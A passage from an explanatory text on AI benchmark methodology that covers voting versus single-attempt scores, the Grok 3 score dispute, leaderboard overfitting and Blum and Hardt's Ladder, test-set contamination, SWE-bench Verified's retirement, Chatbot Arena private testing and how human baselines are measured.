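- **pass@1** is the model's accuracy with one attempt per question, often averaged over several runs to reduce noise.
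- **cons@64**, short for "consensus", takes the most common of 64 answers as the model's answer.
- **Best-of-n** generates n answers and uses a scoring program, or the model itself, to choose one without seeing the reference answer.
- **pass@k** counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is right, so the answer key in effect does the choosing.

These measures can give very different scores for the same model. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly in 90%, 40% and 20% of its attempts. On the second question, its wrong answers are scattered, so the right one is still the most common. On the third, it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With one attempt per question, the model scores 50% on average. With a vote over many attempts, it gets the first two questions right and scores 67%. With pass@64, it almost certainly gets all three and scores 100%. The best-of-64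 score could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how well the scoring program identifies right answers.

Voting therefore helps on questions where the model gives the right answer more often than any other but still often gets the question wrong. When its most common answer is wrong, extra attempts make that answer more likely to win the vote. Two models with the same single-attempt score can gain very different amounts from voting, as RoBERTa and DEKCOR did on CommonsenseQA.

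pass@k usually flatters a model, since a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which attempt to trust. It is a reasonable measure when checking is cheap. Someone trying to break into a computer can run each attack and see whether it works, so for a test of hacking ability, success in any of k attempts may be closer to the real risk than success in one.

### The dispute over Grok 3

xAI released its language model Grok 3 in February 2025. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that the model scored 93.3% on that year's AIME, an American mathematics contest, and stated that this was a cons@64 result, which takes a vote over 64 attempts. xAI's charts also showed scores for OpenAI's models. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, an OpenAI employee objected that people were comparing xAI's 64-attempt votes with a single-attempt score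 for OpenAI's o3-mini (high).

| Model | One attempt (%) | Vote over 64 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6 | – |

When each model gets one attempt, o3-mini comes first and Grok 3 last, but ranking each by its best available score reverses the whole order. Voting added 16 points to Grok 3's score and about 9 to Grok 3 mini's, so xAI's two models also change places.

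Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had only followed OpenAI's practice. OpenAI had published a chart with both kinds of score, but Data Phoenix points out that it showed o3-mini (high) beating an older model, o1 (medium), even when o1 had 64 attempts. Grok 3's lead over o3-mini, by contrast, depended on the unequal conditions.

xAI did publish the single-attempt scores, so a careful reader could make the fairer comparison. It was harder at first. After the launch broadcast, Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* asked what the shaded parts of the bars in xAI's charts meant, and noted that nobody outside could tell how much computing each model had used.

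The single-attempt scores don't show which model is better at mathematics either, because AIME has only 30 questions and the 4.6-point gap between o3-mini and Grok 3 mini amounts to fewer than two of them.

### Parallel agents and the announcements of 2026

Some companies now sell systems that run several agents on the same problem in parallel. One is Grok 4 Heavy, which xAI released in July 2025. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Grok 4 scored 25.4% alone and 38.6% with tools such as web search, while Heavy scored 44.4%. Two rivals scored 26.9% and 24.9%. Using several agents instead of one added 5.8 points. If the rivals also had tools, Grok 4 led comfortably with one agent, and Heavy only widened the lead. If they did not, the fair comparison is with Grok 4's 25.4%, which is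 below the better rival's score.

The price of such a mode gives a rough idea of the extra work. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 Complete Review*, from June 2026, describes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro as "Flagship + parallel" and lists it at $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens, six times the price of plain GPT-5.5. A buyer would want to know how Pro compares with six attempts by the cheaper model. OpenAI kept the two tiers when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with The Next Web (2026) reporting a separate Astra Pro for paying users.

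Recent announcements give more detail about the effort behind a score, though unevenly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 30.3% and used substantially more output tokens. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Vellum reports that Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% in 75. In both cases Astra scored higher with lower reported usage, so extra output or time can't explain its lead.

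Agentpedia gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over five trials. Averaging the trial scores doesn't raise the figure, as voting across trials could.

A table can also mix systems without any voting, as Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5 does. According to LLM Stats, the table gives some test scores from Mythos 5, a sister model with fewer safeguards. Fable 5 hands some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, when its safeguards trigger. That happened in 20.9% of the trials on Terminal-Bench, where Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, which is the figure that applies to its customers.

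Test conditions are harder to match for other companies' models. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* looks at xAI's August 2026 table for Grok 4.6, in which competitors hold seven of the ten top scores. According to a footnote, xAI used each rival's best self-reported or public result. This is generous to the rivals, but their best results may come from different settings or different numbers of attempts.

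### Comparing systems at equal compute

The obvious remedy is to give every system the same amount of computing per question, but no measure of it is perfect. Parameter counts are easy to find, but they don't reflect the number of attempts or the length of the answers. They can also mislead for a single pass. ALBERT, for example, reuses the same weights in every layer, so it does far more arithmetic than its parameter count suggests. Token counts reflect the length of the answers, but a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model. Prices include the seller's profit. Minutes per task depend on the hardware and don't show parallel work, since eight agents working side by side may finish as quickly as one.

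For networks of similar design and size, parameters are good enough. Xu and colleagues (2021) trained several on CommonsenseQA without extra knowledge and reported the best of three runs on the development set:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Development accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 335 | 81.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 76.7 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 418 | 84.6 |
| DeBERTa-xxlarge | 1,500 | 83.8 |

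The first three networks need about the same amount of computing to run, yet DeBERTaV3 leads RoBERTa by 7.9 points. An ensemble of RoBERTa networks gained only 0.4 points on the test set. The two gains were measured on different sets of questions, but the difference between them is large enough to suggest that switching to a better network used computing much more efficiently than running several RoBERTa networks. DeBERTaV3 also scored slightly higher than DeBERTa-xxlarge, which has more than three times as many parameters.

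When the systems differ more, the comparison has to account for how many attempts each can make with the same compute. On the hardware that Steigerwald and colleagues used, one pass of Phi-4 takes as long as almost four passes of Ministral-8B, so a fair comparison would set a single Phi-4 against a vote of three or four Ministral networks. The winner may change with the amount of compute, because a model that gains little from voting can lead with one attempt and trail with 64. A curve of accuracy against compute shows where the lead changes, which a single column of scores can't. Some independent sites already publish part of this information. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 3 Reasoning Beta*, for example, includes a chart of the site's overall index against the cost per task.

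Without such a curve, an unequal comparison can still be informative if the system that uses less computing wins. On CommonsenseQA, DEKCOR scored 80.7% with a single network, while ALBERT + HGN scored 80.0% with an ensemble. DEKCOR's lead is only about eight questions and may be due to luck, but it can't be due to using more networks.

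## Does repeated use of one test set spoil the scores or the ranking?

CommonsenseQA's organisers hide the test answers, but teams can learn a little about them from every score they receive. If a team changes its answer to one question and its score rises, it knows the new answer is right. Even without probing this way, a team that keeps whichever changes score well will keep some that only suit those particular questions, so its score can climb while the system gets no better. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, because each submission depends on the scores of earlier ones. The inflation from adaptive reuse grows with the number of submissions, whereas the winner's curse appears even when every team submits once.

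### An attack with random answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how far a score can climb without any improvement at all. Their attack works on a test in which every answer is yes or no:

1. Submit k sets of random answers and note the score of each.
2. Keep the sets that scored at least 50%.
3. For each question, find the answer that most of the kept sets give, and submit those answers.

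On a test of 4,000 questions, the scores of random answer sets have a standard deviation of 0.79 points, so the kept sets average about 50.6%. Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance, and a majority vote adds up these small advantages, as it does in an ensemble. After k random submissions on a test of n questions, the final score exceeds 50% by about 0.225 × √(k/n). On this test, the score is 53.6% after 100 submissions and 57% after 400. Picking the best of 400 random sets, without combining them, would give only about 52.3%.

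Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated competition with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The public score rose well above chance, while the score on the other 8,000 answers stayed near 50%. The attack still works when scores are coarsely rounded, with errors of up to 1/√n, where n is the number of public answers (1.6 points for 4,000 answers). Limiting submissions slows the attack. CommonsenseQA's two-week rule allows 26 scores a year, enough for the attack to reach about 53% on a yes-or-no test of 1,140 questions.

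### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence is to report less. Their rule, the Ladder, handles each new submission as follows:

1. Score the submission without showing the result to the team.
2. If the score beats the team's best reported score by more than a fixed margin η, report it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, report the old best score again.

Most of the random submissions in the attack would now receive the same score, so the team would learn almost nothing from them. The Ladder is designed only to keep the reported best score close to the true performance of the team's best submission. Under a standard assumption in the theory of computing, no efficient method can keep every score accurate once a team has made more than about n² adaptive submissions.

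The proof counts what a team can learn. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so the reported score can rise only about 1/η times. A list of when it rose, and to what value, describes everything the team has seen. If the team's choices depend only on what it has seen, the number of different systems it could ever submit is limited, and standard statistics can guarantee accurate scores for all of them at once. A smaller margin makes the scores finer but allows more possible histories. With the best compromise, the error is at most of the order of

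(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

Because k appears only inside a logarithm, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 barely changes this bound, while the inflation from the attack under ordinary scoring would grow about tenfold unless it neared its ceiling first. However, the bound shrinks slowly as the test gets longer. Ignoring the logarithm, halving it takes eight times as many questions. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, reduced this to a little under six times with a randomised version. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can get the error below the order of √(log k/n). That limit is lower than the Ladder's bound, so a better rule may exist.

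A good margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt designed a second version that calculates the margin from the submissions. It reports a new score only if the lead over the previous best exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. If the two submissions differ on 100 questions, the new one must lead by more than 10. A lead of that size can easily be luck, but the rule still kept the bias small under the attack.

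Blum and Hardt then replayed a real contest from Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. In its photo-quality competition, 200 teams made 1,785 usable submissions. Kaggle scored them on 3,600 photos for the public leaderboard and another 8,400 for the private one, which decided the final ranking. Within the top ten, the Ladder only swapped sixth and eighth place on the private leaderboard and reordered fifth to seventh on the public one. These systems were already close. When they tested the public leader against the next nine on the private photos, only two differed significantly from it after correction for multiple tests.

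The contest had shown little overfitting under Kaggle's own rules, so the replay is evidence only that the Ladder does little harm to an ordinary competition. The simulated attack and the proof are the evidence that the Ladder protects a leaderboard from overfitting.

### What Kaggle's private scores reveal

The attack shows what could happen, but most teams are trying to build a good system, not to extract the answers. Kaggle competitions make it possible to measure the effect of reusing a test set in practice. Contestants see their public scores and can adapt to them, but they learn their private scores only when the competition ends. The public and private test sets are normally a random split of the same data, so public scores that are consistently higher than private ones suggest overfitting.

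Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions. In most of the 34 that measured accuracy, the average gap was within 2 points and was about as likely to favour the private score as the public one, as chance would produce. Five competitions had larger gaps, and all had a likely cause other than repeated use of the test set. One did not split its data randomly, another drew its test data from only seven people, and three had a public or private set of 90 to 209 examples.

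Signs of overfitting were more common among the top 10% of submissions, but they were small. In an insurance competition with 24,532 submissions, this group's public scores were about a point too high. The competition with the most submissions, 35,247, showed little sign of overfitting even near the top.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set. Of the six commonsense benchmarks described earlier, only HellaSwag comes near that. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank, because near-tied submissions often swap places through noise alone. Kaggle may show less overfitting than other leaderboards, because the private score decides the prize and a team that overfits the public set hurts its own chances. A company that wants a good score for a product launch is usually not tested on a second set.

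### New test sets for old benchmarks

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are benchmarks for recognising what a picture shows. Researchers had tuned systems on both for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for them. They took images from the original sources and followed the original instructions for labelling them, which gave 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Then they tested old and new models on both versions. Some of the results:

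| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet-large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A-large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
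| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 23 | 24 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The drop on ImageNet equaled about five years of progress, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

The best models lost the least accuracy on the new tests. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. This suggests that years of tuning on the old images didn't cause the drop. If they had, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from.

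Recht and colleagues think that the new images were slightly harder. For ImageNet, they had paid workers look at candidate photos and select those that belonged to a given category. They then built three test sets from the same pool of photos:

| Test set | Average share of workers who selected each photo | Average change in accuracy from the original (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match to the original | 0.73 | -11.8 |
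| Photos that at least 70% of workers selected | 0.85 | -3.2 |
| Photos that workers selected most often | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The photos in all three sets had correct labels, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between sets. The scores of nearly all neural networks since AlexNet, the 2012 system that made them popular, span about as many points.

The study does not prove that reuse was harmless. Tuning on the old images could have raised every model's score by a similar amount without changing their order. Recht and colleagues say ruling this out would probably require a test set drawn at random from the same data as the original, which neither benchmark had.

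### Why the order can survive

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall while the order stays the same. Each image has a difficulty τ and each system has a skill s. The system's chance of getting the image right is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the bell-curve probability used earlier for selection on the development set. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the system's accuracy is

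accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

A new test changes μ and σ for every system, but accuracy still rises with skill, so the ranking stays the same. For example, if σ is 1, two systems with skills of 1.5 and 1.0 score 85.6% and 76.0% on a test with average difficulty 0, and 76.0% and 63.8% on one with average difficulty 0.5. Both systems' scores fall, and the weaker system's score falls further, as happened with ImageNet.

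Recht and colleagues present this model, in which one kind of skill determines every answer, as an illustration, not as the true explanation. The ranking can change if a new test is unusually hard for one system, as PIQA was for BERT-large.

Similarity between systems also limits overfitting. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. When models share most of their mistakes, a test set that happens to favour one also favours the others, so trying another model adds little chance of finding one that beats the rest by luck.

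They also calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with a 95% chance that every score is within a point of its true level. A standard calculation gives 257,397 models, and accounting for similarity between models raises that about fourfold. They assumed that nobody chose a model by looking at earlier scores, so both figures are too optimistic for real tuning.

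Researchers' habits may also help. Blum and Hardt point out that people who use the test set only to check whether a new system clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

### Hardt's case for reading benchmarks as rankings

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the Ladder paper and the studies of Kaggle and model similarity, concludes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, that a benchmark is useful for its ranking of models rather than its scores. Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and the ImageNet order also holds on many other sets of images. Researchers built a dataset of noisy web images, ImageNot, to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet, but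 the accuracies were different. On this view, scores of 82.9% and 78.3% are good evidence that the first model is better, but not that it will be right 83% of the time on other pictures.

Hardt does not extend this confidence to language models. One reason is that many of their leaderboards combine several tasks, and a combined ranking can depend on which other models are included. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by average rank, and B leads A because it beats A on two of three tasks. If two weak models are added that come last on those two tasks but land between A and B on the third, B drops from second to fourth on the third task and A takes the overall lead. Leaderboards that average plain accuracies avoid this particular problem.

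The other reason is that nobody outside a company knows what its model was trained on, so a worse model may have been better trained for the test. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) summarises Hardt's view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

### Unequal preparation

A model can be prepared for a test without seeing its questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe adding data relevant to the tested task, such as similar questions, to a model's training. They don't consider this cheating, but it distorts comparisons with models that had less practice. After they adjusted for it, older and newer models showed the same relationship between scale and accuracy, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Some of the newer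 models' apparent advantage therefore came from practice.

The proposed remedy is to give every model the same training before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this for 61 models on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, and benchmarks that had ranked the models in contradictory orders then largely agreed. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found the same for GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of maths problems, using a method that needs no separate training data.

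CommonsenseQA's old leaderboard had something like this remedy built in, because teams usually fine-tuned their systems on the same 9,741 training questions. The remedy shows which model performs better after training for a task. It is less useful to someone who will use a model as sold, without further training.

### Test questions in the training data

Language models learn from huge collections of web text, which often contain test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched one such collection, DCLM-baseline, and found 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) collects earlier results for ten open models, most of which showed signs of having been trained on XCOPA, a multilingual commonsense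 test about causes and effects.

Before training, developers can remove text that matches benchmark questions. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, they found few documents that closely matched questions from the 18 benchmarks they reported, and deleted them. The search looks for runs of eight matching tokens, so it misses paraphrased or translated questions. Outsiders often cannot check for such matches themselves. Zhang et al., in *Position: Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap*, found that developers had published their training data or figures on overlap between training and test data for only nine of 30 models.

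Finding test questions in the training data doesn't show how much they raised the score, and estimates of the effect vary widely. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small models for robots and similar devices, compares scores on full benchmarks with scores after removing questions that overlap with the training data. Most differed by no more than 2.5 points, and some scores rose slightly after the removal.

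*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study of two older sets of programming problems. Models did better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Memorisation probably explains only part of these gaps, because problems that resemble a lot of existing code may also be easier.

A cleaner test would compare each original question with a new version of equal difficulty. Some researchers approximate this by paraphrasing the questions and checking whether the score drops. The score should drop more for a model that has memorised only the original wording than for one that can solve the problem. However, a paraphrase can also accidentally make a question harder.

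### The fate of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 software issues, in August 2024. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

One problem is that the benchmark rejects some correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In one, the tests call a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function any other name fails.

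The other reason is that models had seen the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini did so from little more than a task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes published after the fix.

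The two problems reinforce each other, because a model that remembers the original fix knows the details that the description leaves out. Claude Fable 5 later scored 95.0%, which means it failed only about 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI judged flawed. It may have remembered some fixes and guessed other details from the surrounding code, or some of the tasks may be fairer than OpenAI thought.

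OpenAI did not measure how many points memorization added to each model's score, so its evidence does not show which models ranked too high. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. OpenAI's published examples are specific enough to be convincing whatever its motive, and they include its own model.

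OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited these tasks too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra dates that audit to July 2026, five months after the recommendation. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic kept publishing coding scores in 2026 with footnotes about possible memorisation.

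### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a voting site, not a fixed benchmark. Visitors type their own prompts, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The prompts keep changing, so there is no answer key to memorise, but companies can still use the results to choose between models.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data from 2 million of these comparisons and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would on average have been about two standard errors above the true level. Choosing a version that really is better is legitimate, and votes cast after its release can correct for luck if the organisers exclude the votes from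 the private test.

Frequent testing also gives a company more of the site's prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In one experiment, a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when they raised the share of Arena data in its training from zero to 70%.

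Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site, and their study began with a complaint that Cohere's models appeared there too rarely. They disclose this. They recommend that the site publish every result and let each company test at most three versions at a time.

### Which gaps in rank to trust

The ImageNet results support trusting a lead of several points between systems trained on the same data. ResNet-152 was 4.1 points ahead of VGG-19 on the old images and 5.1 points ahead on the new ones. Smaller leads among the top systems did not carry over to the new images. PNASNet-large was 0.4 points ahead of NASNet-A-large on the old images but ranked two places below it on the new ones. Chance could explain that swap without adaptive reuse, since 0.4 points is only 40 images in a test of 10,000.

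A lead on a public test has to be larger to be convincing when the language models come from different companies, because one model may have been trained on more of the questions. Even the 2.5 points that *IronLLM* treats as a limited effect would be enough to reverse most of the close leads described so far. Two models fine-tuned from the same base are easier to compare, because both benefit from any questions the base memorised.

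Wrong reference answers raise the threshold further. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 37% of the reference answers are wrong in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark for turning plain-language questions into database queries. At that rate, a lead of up to 5.09 points is too small to trust, and nobody can reliably tell the first-placed system from the next 20. In an earlier audit of such benchmarks, correcting the answers moved systems by up to nine places in the ranking. Other audits put the share of errors between 7% and over 50%, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but BIRD's top systems are only 1 to 3 points apart.

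A lead is more convincing if it reappears on questions that neither developer could have seen, such as those in a private test set or those written after both models finished training. If the lead disappears on a new test large enough to detect it, the public ranking may have reflected preparation for the public test.

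## How are human performance figures measured?

The CommonsenseQA paper lists a human accuracy of 88.9% beneath the systems' scores. This is the accuracy of a majority vote among five people, not the score of one person who took the test. Talmor and colleagues drew 100 questions at random, collected answers to each from five crowd workers who had not helped to write the questions, and counted the majority answer as the human answer. The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They did not have to pass a qualification test or be among the experienced workers whom Amazon calls "masters".

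### The precision of the 88.9%

The formula used earlier for systems gives a standard error of √(0.889 × 0.111/100), or about 3.1 points, for the human score of 88.9% on 100 questions, compared with 0.9 points for a system with the same score on the full test set. The human score is therefore compatible with true accuracy from about 82.7% to 95.1%. That 12-point range is wider than the seven-point gap between UnifiedQA and plain RoBERTa on the leaderboard.

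A score on 100 questions should be a whole-number percentage, but the reported figure is 88.9%, and Talmor and colleagues do not explain why. They may have dropped a question on which the vote was tied, since 88 right out of 99 is 88.9%, but 80 out of 90 gives the same figure. The standard error is between 3.1 and 3.3 points either way.

### A vote of five people

A majority vote of five people is an ensemble, and it can gain accuracy in the same way as an ensemble of networks. Suppose that each of five people answers a two-choice question correctly with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if five, four or three of them are right, which has probability

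p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

Five people who each answer only about 74% of questions correctly could produce a human baseline of about 89% if the baseline is scored by majority vote.

That calculation is only an illustration. CommonsenseQA has five options, so the wrong votes can be split and the right answer can win with only two votes. If workers erred independently, each wrong option were equally tempting and ties were broken at random, individual accuracy of about 65.5% would be enough to produce the 88.9% score. But people's mistakes are not independent, because a confusing question confuses most of those who read it. If all five workers had missed the same questions, each would have scored 88.9% alone. The average worker's score probably lies between these extremes, but calculating it would require the workers' separate answers.

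Most systems in the same table were single networks that answered each question once. Comparing them with a vote of five people gives the people the same unfair advantage that an ensemble has over a single model.

### Questions selected for agreement

People also helped decide which questions stayed in the benchmark. Talmor and colleagues report that they had two workers check each question and removed the 15% for which neither worker chose the reference answer.

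A made-up example shows how such a check raises the human score. Suppose that people choose the reference answer 90% of the time on four-fifths of the draft questions, and only 30% of the time on the rest, which are vague or have a doubtful answer. The average person would score 78% on the drafts. If a question is kept when at least one of two checkers agrees with the reference answer, the check keeps 99% of the good questions but only 51% of the doubtful ones. The average person would then score 83% on the remaining questions, with no improvement in ability.

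In HellaSwag, for example, Zellers and colleagues used BERT to filter the machine-written endings. People then scored only 60% on the questions based on video captions, because some of those endings were as plausible as the real one. The researchers ran several rounds of checks in which workers saw the real ending and five machine-written ones, and they replaced the machine-written endings that workers found realistic. They then kept the 25,000 video questions with the highest agreement. Human accuracy on the video questions rose to 94%. On the how-to questions, which needed much less repair, it rose from 93.5% to 96.5%.

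Other benchmarks used similar filters. Huang and colleagues accepted a Cosmos QA question if at least two of three workers picked the intended answer and all three found the text satisfactory. For Social IQA, after an earlier check by three workers, Sap and colleagues had five workers check each development and test question and discarded questions without a majority.

Filtering out questions that people cannot agree on is reasonable, because they are poor tests of common sense and would lower the human score for reasons unrelated to ability. But a human baseline taken after this filtering measures how often new people agree with an answer key that similar people have already approved, not how often people are right about everyday questions in general.

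### Six commonsense baselines compared

The human baselines of the six commonsense benchmarks look alike when they stand beside one another in a paper, but their makers measured them in different ways. The following details come from the benchmarks' own papers, and a dash means that the paper gives no figure or description for the human test:

| Benchmark | People per question | Questions | Summary | Screening | Pay | Human accuracy (%) |
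|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 100 | Majority vote | None | – | 88.9 |
| HellaSwag | 5 | 400 | Majority vote | – | – | 95.6 |
| Social IQA | 3 | 900 test, 900 dev | – | – | – | 84.4 test, 86.9 dev |
| Cosmos QA | 3 | 200 | Majority vote | – | $0.10 per question | 94.0 |
| PIQA | – | – (dev only) | Majority vote | At least 90% on a qualification task | Over $15 an hour | 94.9 (dev) |
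| WinoGrande | 3 | 1,767 test, 1,267 dev | Majority vote | – | – | 94.0 test, 94.1 dev |

Five of the six human accuracy figures come from majority votes. Sap and colleagues state that three new workers answered each Social IQA question, but they don't say whether they took a vote or averaged the workers' scores. If they averaged, the method may partly explain why Social IQA has the lowest human accuracy of the six. Human accuracy on its development and test sets differs by 2.5 points, which is only about 1.5 standard errors, so the two sets may be equally hard for people.

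HellaSwag also lists separate human scores for its development and test sets, 95.7% and 95.6%, but both come from the same measurements. Zellers and colleagues tested people on 200 how-to questions and 200 video questions, then weighted the two results by the mix of questions in each set. The test set has about 6,500 how-to and 3,500 video questions, so its human score is 0.65 × 96.5 + 0.35 × 94.0, or 95.6%. The development set has slightly more how-to questions, which are easier for people, and this accounts for the extra tenth of a point. The standard error is about one point.

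PIQA's screening was the strictest. Bisk and colleagues used only workers who had scored at least 90% on a qualification task, which asked them to tell well-formed questions from poor ones. Workers could also press a button to highlight where the two possible solutions differed, often by a single word. The researchers found that the button made people substantially faster and more accurate. PIQA's 94.9% therefore comes from a vote among selected workers who had this tool, whereas CommonsenseQA used anyone who accepted the job.

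Because of these differences, the human figures cannot show which benchmark is easier for people. CommonsenseQA's 88.9% is six points below PIQA's 94.9%, but PIQA has only two options per question and chose better workers. Sampling error alone could also account for the gap, which is less than twice CommonsenseQA's standard error.

### What people learn before the test

Systems usually train on thousands of questions from a benchmark before they are tested on it, while people often get just a page of instructions. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance on the nine tasks of GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, and examined how much this difference in preparation matters.

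The procedure was the same for every task. Each worker first answered 20 practice questions and could reveal the correct answers. Those who got fewer than 65% right could not continue, but this was a weak filter because workers could change their answers after seeing the correct ones. Five workers then answered each of 500 random test questions, or 145 for WNLI, which has only 147. The main work paid an average of $17 an hour and the practice $7.60. The human average was 87.1, compared with 80.5 for BERT and 83.9 for the best system at the time.

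Nangia and Bowman call their figure a conservative estimate, and two of their results support this. One is on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English. CoLA scores are correlations, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect agreement with the answer key. The crowd workers scored 66.4 by majority vote, while five linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 by majority vote in an earlier test. The students answered a different sample of only 200 sentences, so the 4.9-point gap is uncertain, but one would expect experts to score higher.

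The other result concerns QQP, a test of judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. BERT scored 89.3% and the workers 80.4%. BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, while the workers had seen 20, and Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the labels. "What is the purpose of life?" and "How can I find the purpose of my life?" might or might not count as the same question, and only experience with the labels shows how the benchmark treats such pairs. When trained on just 1,000 pairs, BERT scored 77.8%, below the workers, and with 5,000 it scored 82.2%, slightly above them. The workers' score on QQP therefore reflects their lack of practice more than how well people understand questions.

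The researchers also compared scores on only the questions where all five workers agreed. This should remove both questions that the instructions did not cover and questions that are inherently hard. BERT had learned the labelling conventions from its training data, so it should benefit mainly from removing the hard questions. The human average rose by 6.6 points, to 93.7, and BERT's by only 3.0, to 83.5, which fits the idea that unclear instructions had lowered the human scores. But 93.7 would be too generous as a human baseline, because it excludes the questions that divided the workers, where people make the most mistakes.

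### Training, sampling and pay in other benchmarks

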